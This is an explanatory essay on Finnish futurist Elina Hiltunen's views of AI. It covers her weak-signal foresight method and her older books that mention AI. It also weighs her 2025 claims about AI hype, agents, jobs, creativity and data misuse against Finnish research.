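# Elina Hiltunen's public views on the risks and opportunities of artificial intelligence

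## Who Elina Hiltunen is and how a futurist reasons about AI

Elina Hiltunen is a Finnish futurist, author, columnist and keynote speaker. Her best-known research deals with weak signals, which are small, odd things that have already happened and may be the first signs of a larger change. Futurists like her practise foresight, which means thinking systematically about several possible futures in order to prepare for them or influence them, rather than predicting a single one. Artificial intelligence is one of her subjects, along with climate change, population, consumer habits and war. She has spoken about what AI does to jobs, learning and creative work, and about how companies and governments could misuse it. Much of what she says rests on a general method she worked out long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

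### From polymers to science fiction about war

Hiltunen trained as a chemical engineer at Helsinki University of Technology, now part of Aalto University, and received her master's degree in 1996, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. In Aalto's podcast series *Leading for Interdisciplinary Creativity*, she says she wrote her thesis on polymers at the oil company Neste, among loud machines and in work clothes she hated, and concluded that she did not want to be a chemist. The series comes from the university's IDBM programme, which combines business, design and technology. Hiltunen had joined the programme in its first year, 1995, partly as a "sneaky" way into an art university that had rejected her. In the programme, she first came across scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures that people use to test what they would do in each.

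Hiltunen began her first doctorate in 1998, when the economy was bad and her boss told her that she could start a PhD or lose her job. She later spent four years at home with two small children, and when she returned in 2006 her research material was out of date, so she started over. Her dissertation, *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (2010), consists of five articles and a long summary on how organisations can notice and use early signs of change. She also worked as a futurist at Nokia, the Finland Futures Research Centre and Finpro, the Finnish trade promotion association, and has run her own firm, What's Next Consulting, since 2007, according to Futurist Gerd's *Elina Hiltunen. Dr*. She told the podcast's host, Irina Viippola, that large organisations bored her because they were too slow and had too many rules.

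Hiltunen's second doctorate, at Finland's National Defence University, is on how science fiction can help defence organisations anticipate war. She sat her first exam there on the day Russia attacked Ukraine in February 2022. She read the science fiction that armies and NATO had produced for their own planning, and built tools for writing more of it. *Science fiction in military planning* (Hiltunen and Huhtinen, 2024) presents one such tool. *Future of Information Influence Operations* applies the same idea to propaganda and other influence operations, and *Envisioning New Ways to Use Economic Sanctions and Weaponisation in the Future*, written with Mika Aalto and colleagues, applies it to trade restrictions.

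This sort of fiction is less odd in defence circles than it sounds. NATO marked its 75th anniversary with *NATO 2099*, a graphic novel that draws on 34 writers. *Stranger than fiction*, in The Parliament Magazine, retells the opening scene, in which a future secretary general complains that the alliance's AI systems produce more data than anyone can process.

### Columns, keynotes and one long interview

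Hiltunen's public record is large and mostly in Finnish. Her profile at the speaker bureau A-Speakers, *Elina Hiltunen*, credits her with pieces in the business magazine Talouselämä, the financial news outlet Taloussanomat, Yhteishyvä and Blue Wings, and with a current column in the computer magazine Mikrobitti. She has appeared on Prisma Studio, a science programme of the public broadcaster Yle. The profile also credits her with 14 books, including children's books and a volume of science fiction, and Hiltunen told Viippola that a later book was her fifteenth. In 2011 the Finnish futures research society gave her its Future Prize for her work on weak signals.

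One of the keynotes the bureau offers is "AI, people and the future: threats and opportunities", which it describes as a grounded, human-centred talk on practical uses and ethical problems. This description is sales copy and contains no claim by Hiltunen about AI. It is good evidence that organisations can hire her to lecture on the subject, but it doesn't reliably show what she would tell them.

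The podcast interview is far more useful. It lasts almost 52 minutes, with Hiltunen speaking for most of it and about ten minutes on AI. The transcript file dates from January 2026 and gives no recording date, but several remarks point to 2025. Hiltunen said she had "just defended" her second doctorate and had owned her company, which dates from 2007, for "maybe 18 years". She also talked about the next four years of a Trump administration and dated NATO's recent science fiction to the previous year (the alliance turned 75 in 2024). The A-Speakers page mentions a 2025 award nomination and still describes the doctorate as unfinished, which makes late 2025 slightly more likely than early 2025. Her comments on what AI tools can do therefore refer to the tools of 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release and before the advances of 2026.

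*Finnishing the Future, Futurist insights with Elina Hiltunen* (Cocking, 2022) announced her appearance on the podcast The Futurists on 5 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release.

Futurists are not the only people who explain AI to Finns. Yle interviewed the working-life researcher Hertta Vuorenmaa about AI and work on 9 March 2026 (Aalto University, *Hertta Vuorenmaa interviewed by YLE on the future of work*, 2026). Vuorenmaa expects AI to change both work and the way people organise it, and compares the change with industrialisation and factory automation. *Testaa, tuletko tekoälyn huijaamaksi*, Erkkilä's (2025) master's thesis in ethnology at the University of Turku, examined how news articles from 2023 and 2024 discussed AI. Like Vuorenmaa, Hiltunen uses history, but she thinks history and current data only bring a person up to the present.

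### Facts plus imagination

Hiltunen's formula for anticipating the future is facts plus imagination. She lists the facts as megatrends, trends, weak signals and wild cards in *Kolme avainta tulevaisuuteen* ("Three keys to the future"), an undated handout on the website of Teknologiateollisuus, Finland's technology industry association. A megatrend is a slow, broad and long-lasting change that is already visible, such as population ageing. A wild card is a fast, surprising event with large effects.

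In the podcast, Hiltunen recommends using the most reliable sources to study megatrends, and names the United Nations, the World Health Organization, the UN's climate panel, Finland's statistics office and scientific articles. She warns listeners against relying on social media comment sections. Her latest book at the time had, by her estimate, 250 pages of infographics and 35 pages of references. It includes the UN's middle estimate of about 10.2 billion people in 2100, with the growth concentrated in Africa.

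Hiltunen then uses her imagination to work through several possible futures, which she calls A, B, C and D. She argues that someone may well predict the future correctly, but nobody can know beforehand which prediction is correct. She also jokes that futurists call the future unpredictable to "save our backs". She asks which future she likes and, if it is A, what people should do now to get there. If D is frightening, she asks how they could make it less likely and how they would cope if it came anyway.

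These futures start from the facts already collected. In the thesis, Hiltunen suggests grouping signals into possible trends, then varying the speed and weight of each trend to produce different scenarios against which an organisation can test its strategy. The handout adds the question of whether there are already weak signals of any of these scenarios, which returns the user to the start of the process. A company that has imagined future D knows better what early evidence of it would look like.

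Scenarios without probabilities are hard to score afterwards, because almost any outcome will partly resemble one of them. They can still be useful for planning, but a futurist's list of scenarios should not get the same credit as a successful forecast.

### The coffee-table test

The weak signal is the part of the method most closely associated with Hiltunen. *Weak signals from the future* (Poussa and Ylikoski, 2025), a guide from the Finnish future fund Sitra, still builds on her 2010 definition. People often misuse the term, and Hiltunen devised a test after reading an article in which the chief executive of a big company said the firm was watching weak signals and gave globalisation as an example. She reacted, "Come on, that's a mega trend." Globalisation had been under way for decades and everyone had heard of it, whereas a weak signal is visible in very few places and most people have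 not noticed it.

The test is to mention the thing to colleagues over coffee and watch them. According to the thesis, it may be a weak signal if at least one of the following happens:

- they laugh
- they object that it will never happen
- they wonder about it
- none of them has heard of it
- it turns out to be a taboo

Two finds that Hiltunen mentioned to Viippola would probably get these reactions, while globalisation would get none of them. One was a page on Yle's old-fashioned teletext service that showed a dot on yellow as a light for dark times. The other was a Tinder-style dating event in museums. Both really happened, a point she insists on. Imagination comes in later, when someone asks what the signal could mean.

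Her best illustration is a signal she misjudged. On a trip to Munich with the IDBM programme, she met the chief designer of a Nissan studio, whose car had a strange new device that told him in a woman's voice when to turn. Hiltunen teased him about his artificial woman. She thought a city the size of Munich might need "such a stupid device", but that nobody would ever use one in a small Finnish town. She had shown at least two of the five reactions, laughter and flat dismissal. Car navigators later became ordinary. She was just as scornful when her husband, who worked at Nokia, said that every mobile phone would one day have a camera. She concludes that people should never underestimate new things.

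That lesson is fine as a warning against one's own reflexes, but the stories are weaker evidence than they seem. Hiltunen remembers the navigator because it succeeded. Colleagues have presumably laughed at many gadgets that then disappeared, and those would have passed the test too. The test measures surprise among the people at one table, which depends on who is sitting there. Poussa and Ylikoski give the example of foresight experts in Japan who recorded swimming in cold water after a sauna as a weak signal, though hardly anyone in Finland would find it worth mentioning.

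Hiltunen concedes most of this. She calls the test informal and says it is not an exhaustive scientific list. Her short answer in the thesis to how organisations can pick out the important weak signal from the rest is "that they cannot". The worth of a single signal is clear only in hindsight. Her remedy is to have many people collect many signals, and then have someone sort them into groups and look for a pattern.

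In an example from the thesis, a news story about a robotic suit that makes soldiers stronger is not very informative by itself. But someone who reads it alongside stories about a bionic hand and a bionic contact lens can start to imagine people with machine parts, longer lives, or better care for patients with spinal injuries. Signals that do not fit may be part of a different pattern.

Collecting many signals helps guard against coincidence, but much less against a shared error, since ten articles that repeat one exaggerated press release look like ten signals. Hiltunen addresses this by separating direct observations of a new thing from reports that somebody has already interpreted and passed on, and she tells organisations to trace reports back to their origin. She also warns of "collective blindness", where an organisation accepts only signals that support the future it already believes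 in. By the time there are enough signals to be convincing, however, competitors can see them too, and the warning is no longer very early. Hiltunen accepts that acting on weak signals is risky but argues that the opportunities can be large enough to justify it.

Hiltunen's thesis contains little evidence of how well the method works in practice. In 2007 she asked futurists where they find weak signals, and their personal contacts were the top source. She also tested the Futures Window, a display that shows employees pictures of weak signals in places such as a cafeteria, and viewers liked it. She did not count in either study how many clusters of signals later grew into trends. There is better support for the more modest claim that weak signals help people think more flexibly. Hiltunen sits on a company board that spends about 15 minutes of each meeting on them, and she says that quite a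 few good ideas have come out of it. In the thesis, she recommends them more for "what if" questions than for forecasts.

AI as a whole would fail the coffee-table test today, because everyone at the table would already have heard of it. Hiltunen was already treating it as a trend in the Finnish handout, which cites a 2019 book of hers and lists AI first among technology trends, together with machine learning and predictive algorithms. Her reasoning about AI therefore starts from what is already visible. In the Aalto University interview, she describes what the tools already do, including in her own work, then asks where they might be in 10 or 20 years and what people should do now to avoid the worst of those futures. Listeners can check her description of the tools, but the later steps depend on which futures she chooses to imagine, and she admits that her studies at the National Defence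 University have drawn her towards the dark ones.

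## AI in Hiltunen's books and talks before ChatGPT

Hiltunen wrote about AI, as one technology among dozens, at least eight years before ChatGPT appeared. She and her husband Kari, an engineer with a doctorate who had also worked at Nokia, published *Teknoelämää 2035* in Finnish in February 2014, and an updated English edition followed in 2015. *Technolife 2035* (Hiltunen and Hiltunen, 2015) covers ten fields of technology: energy, transport, nanotechnology, materials, biosciences, green technology, robotics, information technology, medicine and space. It then tells a love story to show what life in 2035 might be like.

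### One entry among many

"Artificial intelligence" is one of fifteen sub-headings in the 43-page chapter on information technology, the longest of the ten chapters. Robotics has its own chapter, which ends with the question "Can a robot be smart?", and the transport chapter includes a section on intelligence and automation on the roads. The couple say they chose technologies based on their own interests, the material they had and the likely effect on society. They read hundreds of articles and interviewed more than twenty people, including Harri Valpola of the Finnish firm Zen Robotics and Ville Peltola of IBM.

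An infographic from the book has the same arrangement. Hiltunen reused it in *Esityksen tiivistelmä* ("Summary of the presentation"), an undated set of slides held by the Association of Finnish Municipalities. AI appears there as a single word, *tekoäly*, in a cluster of more than a dozen information technology entries, including sensors, smart dust, the cloud and wearable computers. A separate robotics cluster has drones, automated traffic, robot companions and service robots.

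The caption describes the picture only as presenting some interesting technologies from the book, which gives no reason to read it as a ranking. The picture includes much of what people now call AI under other names, such as algorithms and automated traffic, but nothing in it identifies AI as a technology that might change all the others.

In the preface, the couple imagine someone pulling the book out of a drawer in 2035 and finding it quaint, partly because it was "written by two humans instead of an algorithm". This is a joke, and they don't explain how an algorithm would come to write books, so it hardly counts as a forecast of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video). Still, the guess was sound and, if anything, too cautious, since by 2023 people were publishing books written with ChatGPT.

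They expected to be wrong about many other things. They write that "predicting is impossible" and promise readers in 2035 some laughs at what they missed.

### Romeo and Juliet in three futures

The last part of the book retells Romeo and Juliet in Veronice City, in three versions of 2035. Technology has failed in the first, developed as expected in the second, and developed faster than expected in the third. In the second version, progress has been steady and technology is an important part of nearly everyone's day. In the third, technology is everywhere and has helped to solve ageing, many diseases and the climate problem.

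Hiltunen and Hiltunen believe that human relations will remain the greatest influence on people's lives, however technology changes. They rightly present this as a belief. Their three tales can illustrate it but can't test it, because a love story is bound to make love look important.

The three worlds also differ, by definition, in how far technology has advanced. But they don't distinguish between fast AI progress that goes well and fast AI progress that goes badly, which is an important difference. The couple do allow for the second possibility in the preface, where they write that technology "always has two sides". They say it solves one difficult problem and may cause several new ones, which some newer technology is then supposed to fix.

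### Why some inventions catch on

The opening chapters give a general account of technological change, with nothing specific to AI. They are the fullest statement of how Hiltunen thought a technology gets from the laboratory into ordinary life.

The couple start from the view that inventions very rarely, if ever, reach the market quickly. It takes years or decades, if it happens at all, and by then the invention has changed a lot. The market, other technology, society and chance can speed this up or hold it back, and often the same thing does both. Competitors can learn from a patent how an invention works, and the patent pushes them to find a way around it. But one technology leader described patents to the couple as a strategic minefield, which companies lay to keep rivals out of areas they have no use for themselves. A common standard lets products work together, but later makes it slow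 and expensive to move to a better one.

In this account, a technology that works can also fail because people don't want it. Apple announced its Newton tablet in 1993, before the market was ready for it. In 2013 the seed company Monsanto gave up trying to bring new genetically modified crops to Europe because of hostility to them there.

Hiltunen and Hiltunen base their stages of adoption on 1957 research by Bohlen and Beal on how farmers took up new techniques. A person hears of something new, gets interested, weighs it up, tries it on a small scale and then adopts it or doesn't. A few people go through these steps much earlier than the rest, and the couple advise forecasters to watch the ones who have "gone crazy" over something new.

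They also draw on the Finnish consumer researcher Mika Pantzar's idea that people tame a technology. It begins as an exciting toy, becomes an everyday object and finally a necessity, and its purpose may change along the way. For example, the telephone's early promoters meant it to carry news, as radio later did, and some people in North America tried to stop women from using it to gossip.

Pantzar also collects old fears. People thought that radio was dangerous because it contained so much electricity, that television would make American housewives worse at their work, and that video would turn the young into "vidiots". The couple add the spinners who sabotaged the Spinning Jenny, a 1767 spinning machine, and the activists who destroyed genetically modified crops.

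A list like this encourages readers to discount the next fear too. The spinners don't really belong on it because, unlike the people who feared radio, they were right. They were afraid for their livelihoods, and machines later destroyed hand spinning as a trade. The rule that new technology spreads slowly also only partly fits generative AI, since the research took decades but the public took up ChatGPT within weeks.

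### Ten megatrends, and AI below them

Hiltunen organised her next large survey of the future, *Tulossa huomenna* ("Coming tomorrow", 2019), around ten megatrends, the slow, broad changes that make up part of her "facts". The municipal slides contain another list, probably a little older than the book's, because the newest title they mention is from 2017.

| Place in list | Municipal slides (2017 or later) | *Tulossa huomenna* (2019) |
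|---|---|---|
| 1 | Population growth | Climate change |
| 2 | Population ageing | Population growth |
| 3 | Urbanisation | Changing population structure |
| 4 | Development of technology | Urbanisation |
| 5 | Digitalisation | Globalisation |
| 6 | Climate change and pollution | Growing wealth and consumption |
| 7 | Growing wealth and middle class | Growing inequality |
| 8 | Growing consumption, shrinking resources | Pollution and shrinking resources |
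| 9 | Internationalisation | Digitalisation |
| 10 | Growing inequality | Development of technology |

Neither list includes AI, which belongs under digitalisation and the development of technology. Climate change rose from sixth place in the earlier list to first in the later one, while technology and digitalisation dropped to the bottom. Hiltunen doesn't say that the order means anything, so the change is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with what she said three years later.

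Antti Puupponen, who teaches at the University of Jyväskylä, reviewed the book for a Finnish journal of rural studies in *Huomisen maaseutu* ("Tomorrow's countryside", 2019) and found its author rather optimistic about technology. Puupponen linked the book to ecological modernisation, a family of theories that often tie technological development to cultural change.

The examples in the review mostly come from food and materials. Hiltunen writes that eating meat and using dairy products is not sustainable, and hopes that laboratory-grown meat can solve part of the problem. She calls the circular economy a brilliant innovation and manure the "brown gold" of the future, because it can yield biogas. She wants clean methods for food production in general, but places her hopes particularly in innovation and technology.

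That gives the judgement some support, but someone can be hopeful about cultured meat and worried about AI. About AI, Puupponen says only that Hiltunen discusses it along with globalisation, digitalisation and other advanced technology, and that she connects these subjects with the rise of populism and hate speech, which does not sound especially optimistic.

Hiltunen ends the book with the UN's 17 goals for 2030. She argues that technology can help a great deal with the world's big problems, but that cooperation, hard political decisions and, above all, a change in how people think are also needed. *Technolife 2035* makes a similar argument, that what happens to an invention depends on laws, politics and attitudes as well as on engineers.

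### September 2022: climate first, AI as fiction

The clearest evidence of where AI stood among Hiltunen's concerns just before ChatGPT is *Finnishing the Future*, an English-language episode of the podcast The Futurists released on 30 September 2022. Francis Hellyer also interviewed her about technology and human life for the podcast Tech to the Future. That episode is undated, and its description, which credits her with 12 books and announces two more, is not enough to place it before or after ChatGPT.

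Brett King, one of the two hosts of The Futurists, opened Hiltunen's episode with a survey in which about 36% of AI researchers agreed that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe. He then moved on to asteroids and a Volvo that won't start if the driver is drunk, and nobody asked Hiltunen about the survey.

When her turn came, she named climate change and the loss of biodiversity as "the biggest threats of the humankind". She said she begins every talk with them, even if the client has booked one on health, logistics, technology or digitalisation. She argued that rising seas and shortages of food and fresh water would drive people from their homes and might lead to wars. She also likes to tell clients about a large LED display at a railway station with a notice saying that the hottest summer since 1937 had broken it. She thinks every organisation will run into small effects like this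 as well as the storms and melting glaciers.

The hosts were also keen on climate and kept returning to it, so the share of the hour spent on it is weak evidence of her priorities. Her account of how she opens her talks is better evidence, because it describes what she does when she speaks alone.

Hiltunen also came across in the conversation as more cautious than Puupponen's picture of an optimist suggests. She had hope, and cited the international ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, as an example of governments agreeing on something difficult. But she did not want to rely on climate engineering. She called putting sulphuric acid into aircraft fuel to cool the planet "risky business" because nobody can know what would happen. She preferred replacing fossil fuels and planting trees.

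Asked which future technology she most hoped for, Hiltunen chose synthetic biology, which she described as a kind of extreme gene manipulation. She said it might one day give her a black Labrador that glows on dark Finnish winter walks. She was less pleased with graphene, a form of carbon. While writing the 2014 book, she had expected it to boom, but eight years later she was still waiting. She agreed with the hosts that manufacturing it in quantity was a problem.

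Graphene and AI had equal standing in the 2014 infographic. Graphene then stalled while AI took off, and a reader could not have predicted this from the infographic. Hiltunen deserves some credit for including AI, but not much, given how many other things she included.

She spoke at some length about information influence, meaning attempts by states to sway opinion in other countries. She said the internet has removed the borders and pointed to Russia's efforts in the 2016 American election. Her main hope was education, since well-educated people may be better at recognising what is untrue. She did not mention jobs, automation, or the use of AI to produce propaganda.

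Hiltunen turned to AI only near the end, when the hosts wanted a vision of the far future. The narrator of her latest science fiction book, she said, is an AI that reads people's minds and influences their dreams. It runs on a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. She thought quantum computing would rapidly make AI much more important, and hoped that such an "artificial quantum entity" would be kind to people and help with some of their big problems.

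In this telling, people depend on the kindness of a machine that can read their minds and alter their dreams. Hiltunen did not say what would make it kind, or what anyone could do if it were not. She was summarising a novel in a minute or so, so it would be unfair to treat this as her considered view of AI risk. The technical guess has not held up so far, because the rapid progress in AI since then has come from ordinary chips, with practically no contribution from quantum computers.

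## Jobs, learning and creative work in the age of generative AI

By 2025 Hiltunen no longer relied on quantum computing to explain why AI mattered. When Viippola asked her in the Aalto University interview how AI was changing life and work, she first said people were living in AI hype, or a bubble. She then called the progress since ChatGPT's launch amazing and said the tools had already changed her own work a lot.

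### A bubble around something useful

Hiltunen supported the warning about hype by pointing out that people began talking about AI in the 1950s, and that the field has since gone through "summers", when investment and research grow, and "winters", when money and interest dry up. She also noted that although generative AI was new, older kinds of AI were already filtering spam and recommending things online. She expected AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, to come next, and thought they would "definitely" change how people work.

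Hiltunen's belief in both the bubble and the change is consistent. Investors overpaid for internet companies in the late 1990s, but the internet still changed everyday life. However, she didn't say whether she meant share prices or inflated promises, or how anyone would know that the bubble had burst, so nobody can judge whether that part of her view is right. *Työelämän suunta / Teknologinen muutos* (Alasoini, Immonen et al., 2025), a Finnish Institute of Occupational Health report on working life in 2035, cites a remark by the American futurist Roy Amara that fits her position well. Amara said that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run.

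Hiltunen's expectation about agents has held up. Hyytinen (2025), in *Mitä tekoäly ja sen kehitys merkitsevät taloudelle ja tutkimukselle?* ("What do AI and its development mean for the economy and research?"), gives the example of an agent that a company asks to find the best customer information system. The agent reads suppliers' websites, compares the options, and may rank the offers and request quotations. Hyytinen, an economics professor at Hanken School of Economics, thought the agents of 2025 could not yet manage very demanding tasks and still needed a person to approve their decisions along the way. He also reported widespread disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 and suspected that the gains from making models bigger were shrinking.

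By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hiltunen deserves only modest credit for anticipating this, since AI companies were already promoting agents throughout 2025. But she did avoid treating past AI winters as proof that another was about to start.

### Who gets the jobs

Hiltunen's argument about jobs is short, and goes roughly like this:

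1. The tools are very effective and have already changed expert work.
2. They will replace some jobs.
3. Employers will still need people.
4. Experts who use the tools will compete with experts who don't, and the users will win the jobs.

Hiltunen concluded that white-collar workers have to get to know AI tools. Few people would now dispute that the tools are effective or that some jobs will disappear. But she gave no reason for thinking that employers will still need people, and later in the interview she came close to doubting it herself.

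The claim about competition is plausible when one worker competes with another, but it can't be used to predict how many jobs there will be. Suppose ten translators each translate ten documents a week, and an AI tool doubles what each of them can do. If clients still want a hundred documents a week, only five translators are needed. The five who use the tool best will probably keep their jobs, as Hiltunen expects, but five would lose their jobs even if all ten learned to use it equally well. If lower prices lead clients to order two hundred documents, all ten can stay. In this example, the number of jobs depends on demand, which an individual translator can't change by taking a course.

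Hyytinen describes how economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which AI can affect in four ways. It can take over tasks that people used to do, such as translation and customer service. It can further automate work that already relies on machines. It can make people more productive at the tasks they keep, and it can create new tasks, such as expert work on using AI effectively. In her argument, Hiltunen covers the losses and the productivity gains but leaves out the new tasks, which are one of the better reasons to expect that people will still have work.

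Who benefits may also depend on the type of AI. Hyytinen draws on a theoretical model by the economists Ide and Talamas, who distinguish AI assistants from AI co-workers that do tasks independently. In the model, assistants mostly benefit less skilled people by helping them solve problems they couldn't solve before, while independent co-workers mostly benefit the most skilled. If agents are the next step, as Hiltunen expects, knowing the tools may matter less than being very good at the underlying work. However, this is only a model, and the workplace studies Hyytinen cites have mixed results.

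New graduates are some of the people with the most to lose from AI. Hyytinen asks whether employers will hire fewer of them if AI can do beginners' usual tasks, and where beginners would then get the experience they need to become experts. Graduates could fail to find a job at a company even if they use AI better than anyone who works there.

Other Finnish researchers also expect people to go on working, and they explain why in more detail. Alasoini and colleagues expect AI to replace more and more tasks, but they see rising productivity as an important source of new work. How much productivity will rise is uncertain. Hyytinen cites an estimate by Kuusi that AI would add slightly less than half a percentage point a year to Finnish economic growth over the next decade, a useful but modest gain.

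For Alasoini and colleagues, the outcome also depends on what employers and governments do. In their hopeful version of 2035, employers adopt AI mainly to strengthen workers, who have a say in how it is introduced. In the threatening version, a few global companies own the key technology, the gains go to a small group, and AI increasingly replaces people in many occupations.

"Technology removes certain tasks, and new ones take their place," Vuorenmaa told Yle in March 2026, according to Aalto University's summary, although she thought the change might be faster and broader this time. History supports her claim about new tasks for whole economies over several decades, but it is less reassuring for individuals, such as the hand spinners. All of this Finnish material consists more of arguments and scenarios than of counts of jobs lost and gained. Until recently there was little to count because,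 as Alasoini and colleagues note, AI had been an essential part of work only for a small group of experts.

Vuorenmaa also says that people decide how they use technology and what future they build with it. That makes the future of work a matter for society, whereas Hiltunen's advice on jobs leaves most of the effort to individual workers.

### Learning without outsourcing the thinking

Hiltunen advises creative people and entrepreneurs to keep learning. In large organisations, she found that she was "only one small part of the machine" and that her employer could throw her away, so she built up skills she would keep wherever she worked. She told young people that their education does not end when they graduate.

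She also wants people to tell others what they can do, because skills nobody knows about are of little use. She hates the phrase "branding yourself" and prefers "branding your skills". She believes even people with permanent jobs should think a little like entrepreneurs.

Hyytinen's article contains an economic argument for learning widely. Most jobs require several skills at once, so the value of one skill depends on the others a person has. Someone whose skills combine well with many others also has more options for retraining. Hiltunen's mixture of chemistry, business, design and military studies is an extreme example. It has worked for her, but one successful career is weak evidence for the argument. Self-promotion, like skill with AI, may move one applicant ahead of another without creating a vacancy.

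Hiltunen's most memorable advice is "don't outsource your thinking to artificial intelligence". She didn't explain what counts as thinking, and the competition she describes encourages the opposite. If the jobs go to experts who work faster, experts have a reason to hand over as much work as possible, including some of the thinking, at least until someone notices the resulting mistakes.

The two pieces of advice can both be followed if people let AI produce things but choose the question, check the answer and decide what to do with it themselves. Hyytinen's idea of AI literacy is close to this. It includes technical understanding, the ability to delegate work to agents and steer them, and enough critical thinking to spot flaws in what they produce. Vuorenmaa also lists analytical and critical thinking, digital literacy and collaboration among the skills people need.

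People acquire judgement largely by doing the work. Hiltunen had been writing about the future for years before ChatGPT appeared, so she can presumably tell a good scenario from a poor one. A student who has always let AI write the first draft may not be able to. Alasoini and colleagues describe a related danger in their threatening scenario, where employees who have to follow an AI system's decisions lose skills and professional pride.

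This matters most for schools, but when Hiltunen discussed education in the interview, she talked only about university and lifelong learning. She did not say whether pupils should write essays with AI or how teachers should then assess them. The report by Alasoini and colleagues is more specific. In its hopeful scenario, Finns start learning about AI in early childhood education, and the report recommends putting creative and social intelligence first when planning what people study.

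### Seven cards and a podcast

Alasoini and colleagues recommend this because they think creative and social intelligence are people's best protection as technology takes over more work. Their examples of creative intelligence are asking new kinds of questions and producing artistic experiences.

Hiltunen doesn't think creativity offers much protection from AI. She said AI will affect creative businesses, since it can already make music, pictures and videos, and many image search results are AI-made. She disagrees with people who say creativity is the one thing machines can't manage. In her view, creativity means combining two things that nobody has combined before, and she sees no reason why only humans could do that.

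Hyytinen's article partly supports her view. He writes that new ideas tend to be recombinations of old ones, and that language models combine concepts, results and structures from their training material in complicated ways. Alasoini and colleagues were more doubtful in 2025. They wrote that language models had not been at their best in producing completely new solutions, and that making the models bigger would not fix this alone. That doubt is harder to defend now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

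Hiltunen's first example comes from her work on science fiction and war. She made a tool that randomly picks seven cards, which set elements of a story such as the enemy, the target and the technology involved. She gives the cards to a chatbot, apparently Google's Gemini, and asks for a story about a future war. She then puts the story into NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into other formats, and asks for a video, which is ready within minutes.

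The random draw is meant to produce variety. Hiltunen and Huhtinen analysed the 12 stories in a 2016 NATO report, *Visions of Warfare 2036*, and found them rather similar. They designed a scenario card to get more varied stories, and the seven-card tool is probably a version of it. If each card had, say, ten possible values, there would be ten million different sets of seven.

But by Hiltunen's definition, the creative step was over before the AI started writing, because the random draw had already combined things that nobody had combined before. Hardly anyone would call a shuffled pack of cards creative, even though its order is almost certainly new. Most of the ten million sets would probably make dull or absurd stories. For this reason, psychologists who study creativity usually require a creative product to be useful or valuable as well as new.

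The AI had to turn seven unrelated elements into one story rather than just shuffle them, and that may well deserve to be called creative. But Hiltunen didn't say how good the stories were, or whether they helped anyone think of a danger they would otherwise have missed. Hiltunen and colleagues wrote two scenarios about sanctions and weaponisation to find weak points in the technologies that a society's critical functions depend on, which suggests that a useful story would expose such weak points. A story that exposed none would be of little use to a defence planner, even if it were strange and new.

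So novelty alone isn't enough for creativity, but this doesn't prove that machines can't be creative, since an AI might also learn to tell which stories are worth reading. But the example makes the advice about outsourcing harder to follow, because working out the consequences of an odd combination is a large part of the thinking in foresight.

In the second example, Hiltunen gave NotebookLM a one-page column she had written about turning cars into weapons. The tool made a 12-minute podcast in which a man's voice and a woman's voice discussed the column in Finnish. The voices even used the filler sounds people make while they think, which shows how closely the software can imitate a conversation.

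Twelve minutes of talk is well over a thousand words, probably more than twice the length of the column, and Hiltunen didn't say whether the added material was accurate or interesting. Her example is good evidence that AI can sound like two presenters, but weaker evidence that it can replace what they know, because she supplied the subject and the starting text. Viippola joked that she should give her own interview questions to an AI. The AI could hardly have told the story of the navigator in Munich unless Hiltunen had already written it down somewhere.

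Both results impressed Hiltunen and made her uneasy. She called the AI's creative work "scary", and after describing the podcast she asked, "So where do we need the humans?" She did not answer, although earlier in the conversation she had been confident that people would be necessary. The examples were similar to her own work, since she writes scenarios and talks about the future for a living.

In June 2025, Hiltunen gave a keynote on science fiction and technology at a futures conference in Turku. Writing about it in the Finland Futures Research Centre's *Futuuri*, Martyn Richards described imagination as a fundamental resource for coping with uncertainty. The wording is his, but it fits her formula of facts plus imagination. If machines can also supply imagination, as she believes, imagination can remain valuable without keeping imaginative people in work.

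That would leave social intelligence, which Alasoini and colleagues say people use when negotiating, persuading and looking after others. They expect it to remain necessary, but they concede that talking to a machine can already resemble talking to a person in many ways.

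## Misuse, ethics, regulation and preparing for bad outcomes

In the Aalto University interview, Hiltunen warned people not to outsource their thinking, then spent about a minute listing several problems with AI. She returned to only one of them, the use of personal data, when the conversation turned to regulation.

### Four problems with AI

- AI uses energy and water and adds to electronic waste. Data centres need electricity to run the models and often water to cool the machines, which their owners eventually scrap.
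- A model is only as good as the material its developers train it on. If a hiring tool learns from the records of a company that mostly hired men, it may go on favouring men.
- AI is a "black box". Engineers can look up every number inside a large model but usually can't turn the numbers into a reason, so someone who is refused a loan may never find out why.
- People often don't know who is using their information, or for what.

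Progress in AI affects these problems differently. Better chips can reduce the energy needed for each answer, although total use still rises if people ask for many more answers. Better models may be less biased. But progress can make the problem with personal data worse, because software that predicts people's behaviour well gives its owner power over them, while bad predictions are mostly a nuisance.

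### What a smartwatch gives away

Everyone already leaves a "digital footprint" that Hiltunen called amazing. Devices such as her own smartwatch add information about the body, and she expects much more such data. She argued that whoever combines all this information can better predict what people will do and how they think. She found it very scary to imagine what big companies could do with that ability, or what would happen to the information in a dictatorship.

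The claim about behaviour is easy to accept, since online recommendations already depend on predicting it. Predicting thoughts is harder. If a watch records that its wearer's pulse rose during a politician's speech, the wearer may have been angry, enthusiastic or climbing the stairs. Nobody could tell which from the pulse alone, but someone who also knew where the wearer was and what they wrote online that evening could make a good guess. Body data is therefore most revealing when combined with the other data people already leave behind.

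A company can use such predictions to sell things or set prices, and a dictatorship can use them to arrest people, even if the predictions are poor. Hiltunen and colleagues imagined something similar in their 2025 study of sanctions and weaponisation. In their "Black world" of 2050, climate change is out of control, and an authoritarian state with too few police officers uses robots as guards and prison supervisors. It also relies on AI, big data and predictive algorithms to stop crimes before they happen.

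An algorithm that predicts violent crime can be highly accurate and still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning a violent crime, and the algorithm correctly flags 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would then have a list of 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people. Independent courts would throw out most of the cases, but a government without such courts could treat everyone on the list as a suspect, and other residents would become careful about what they say and do.

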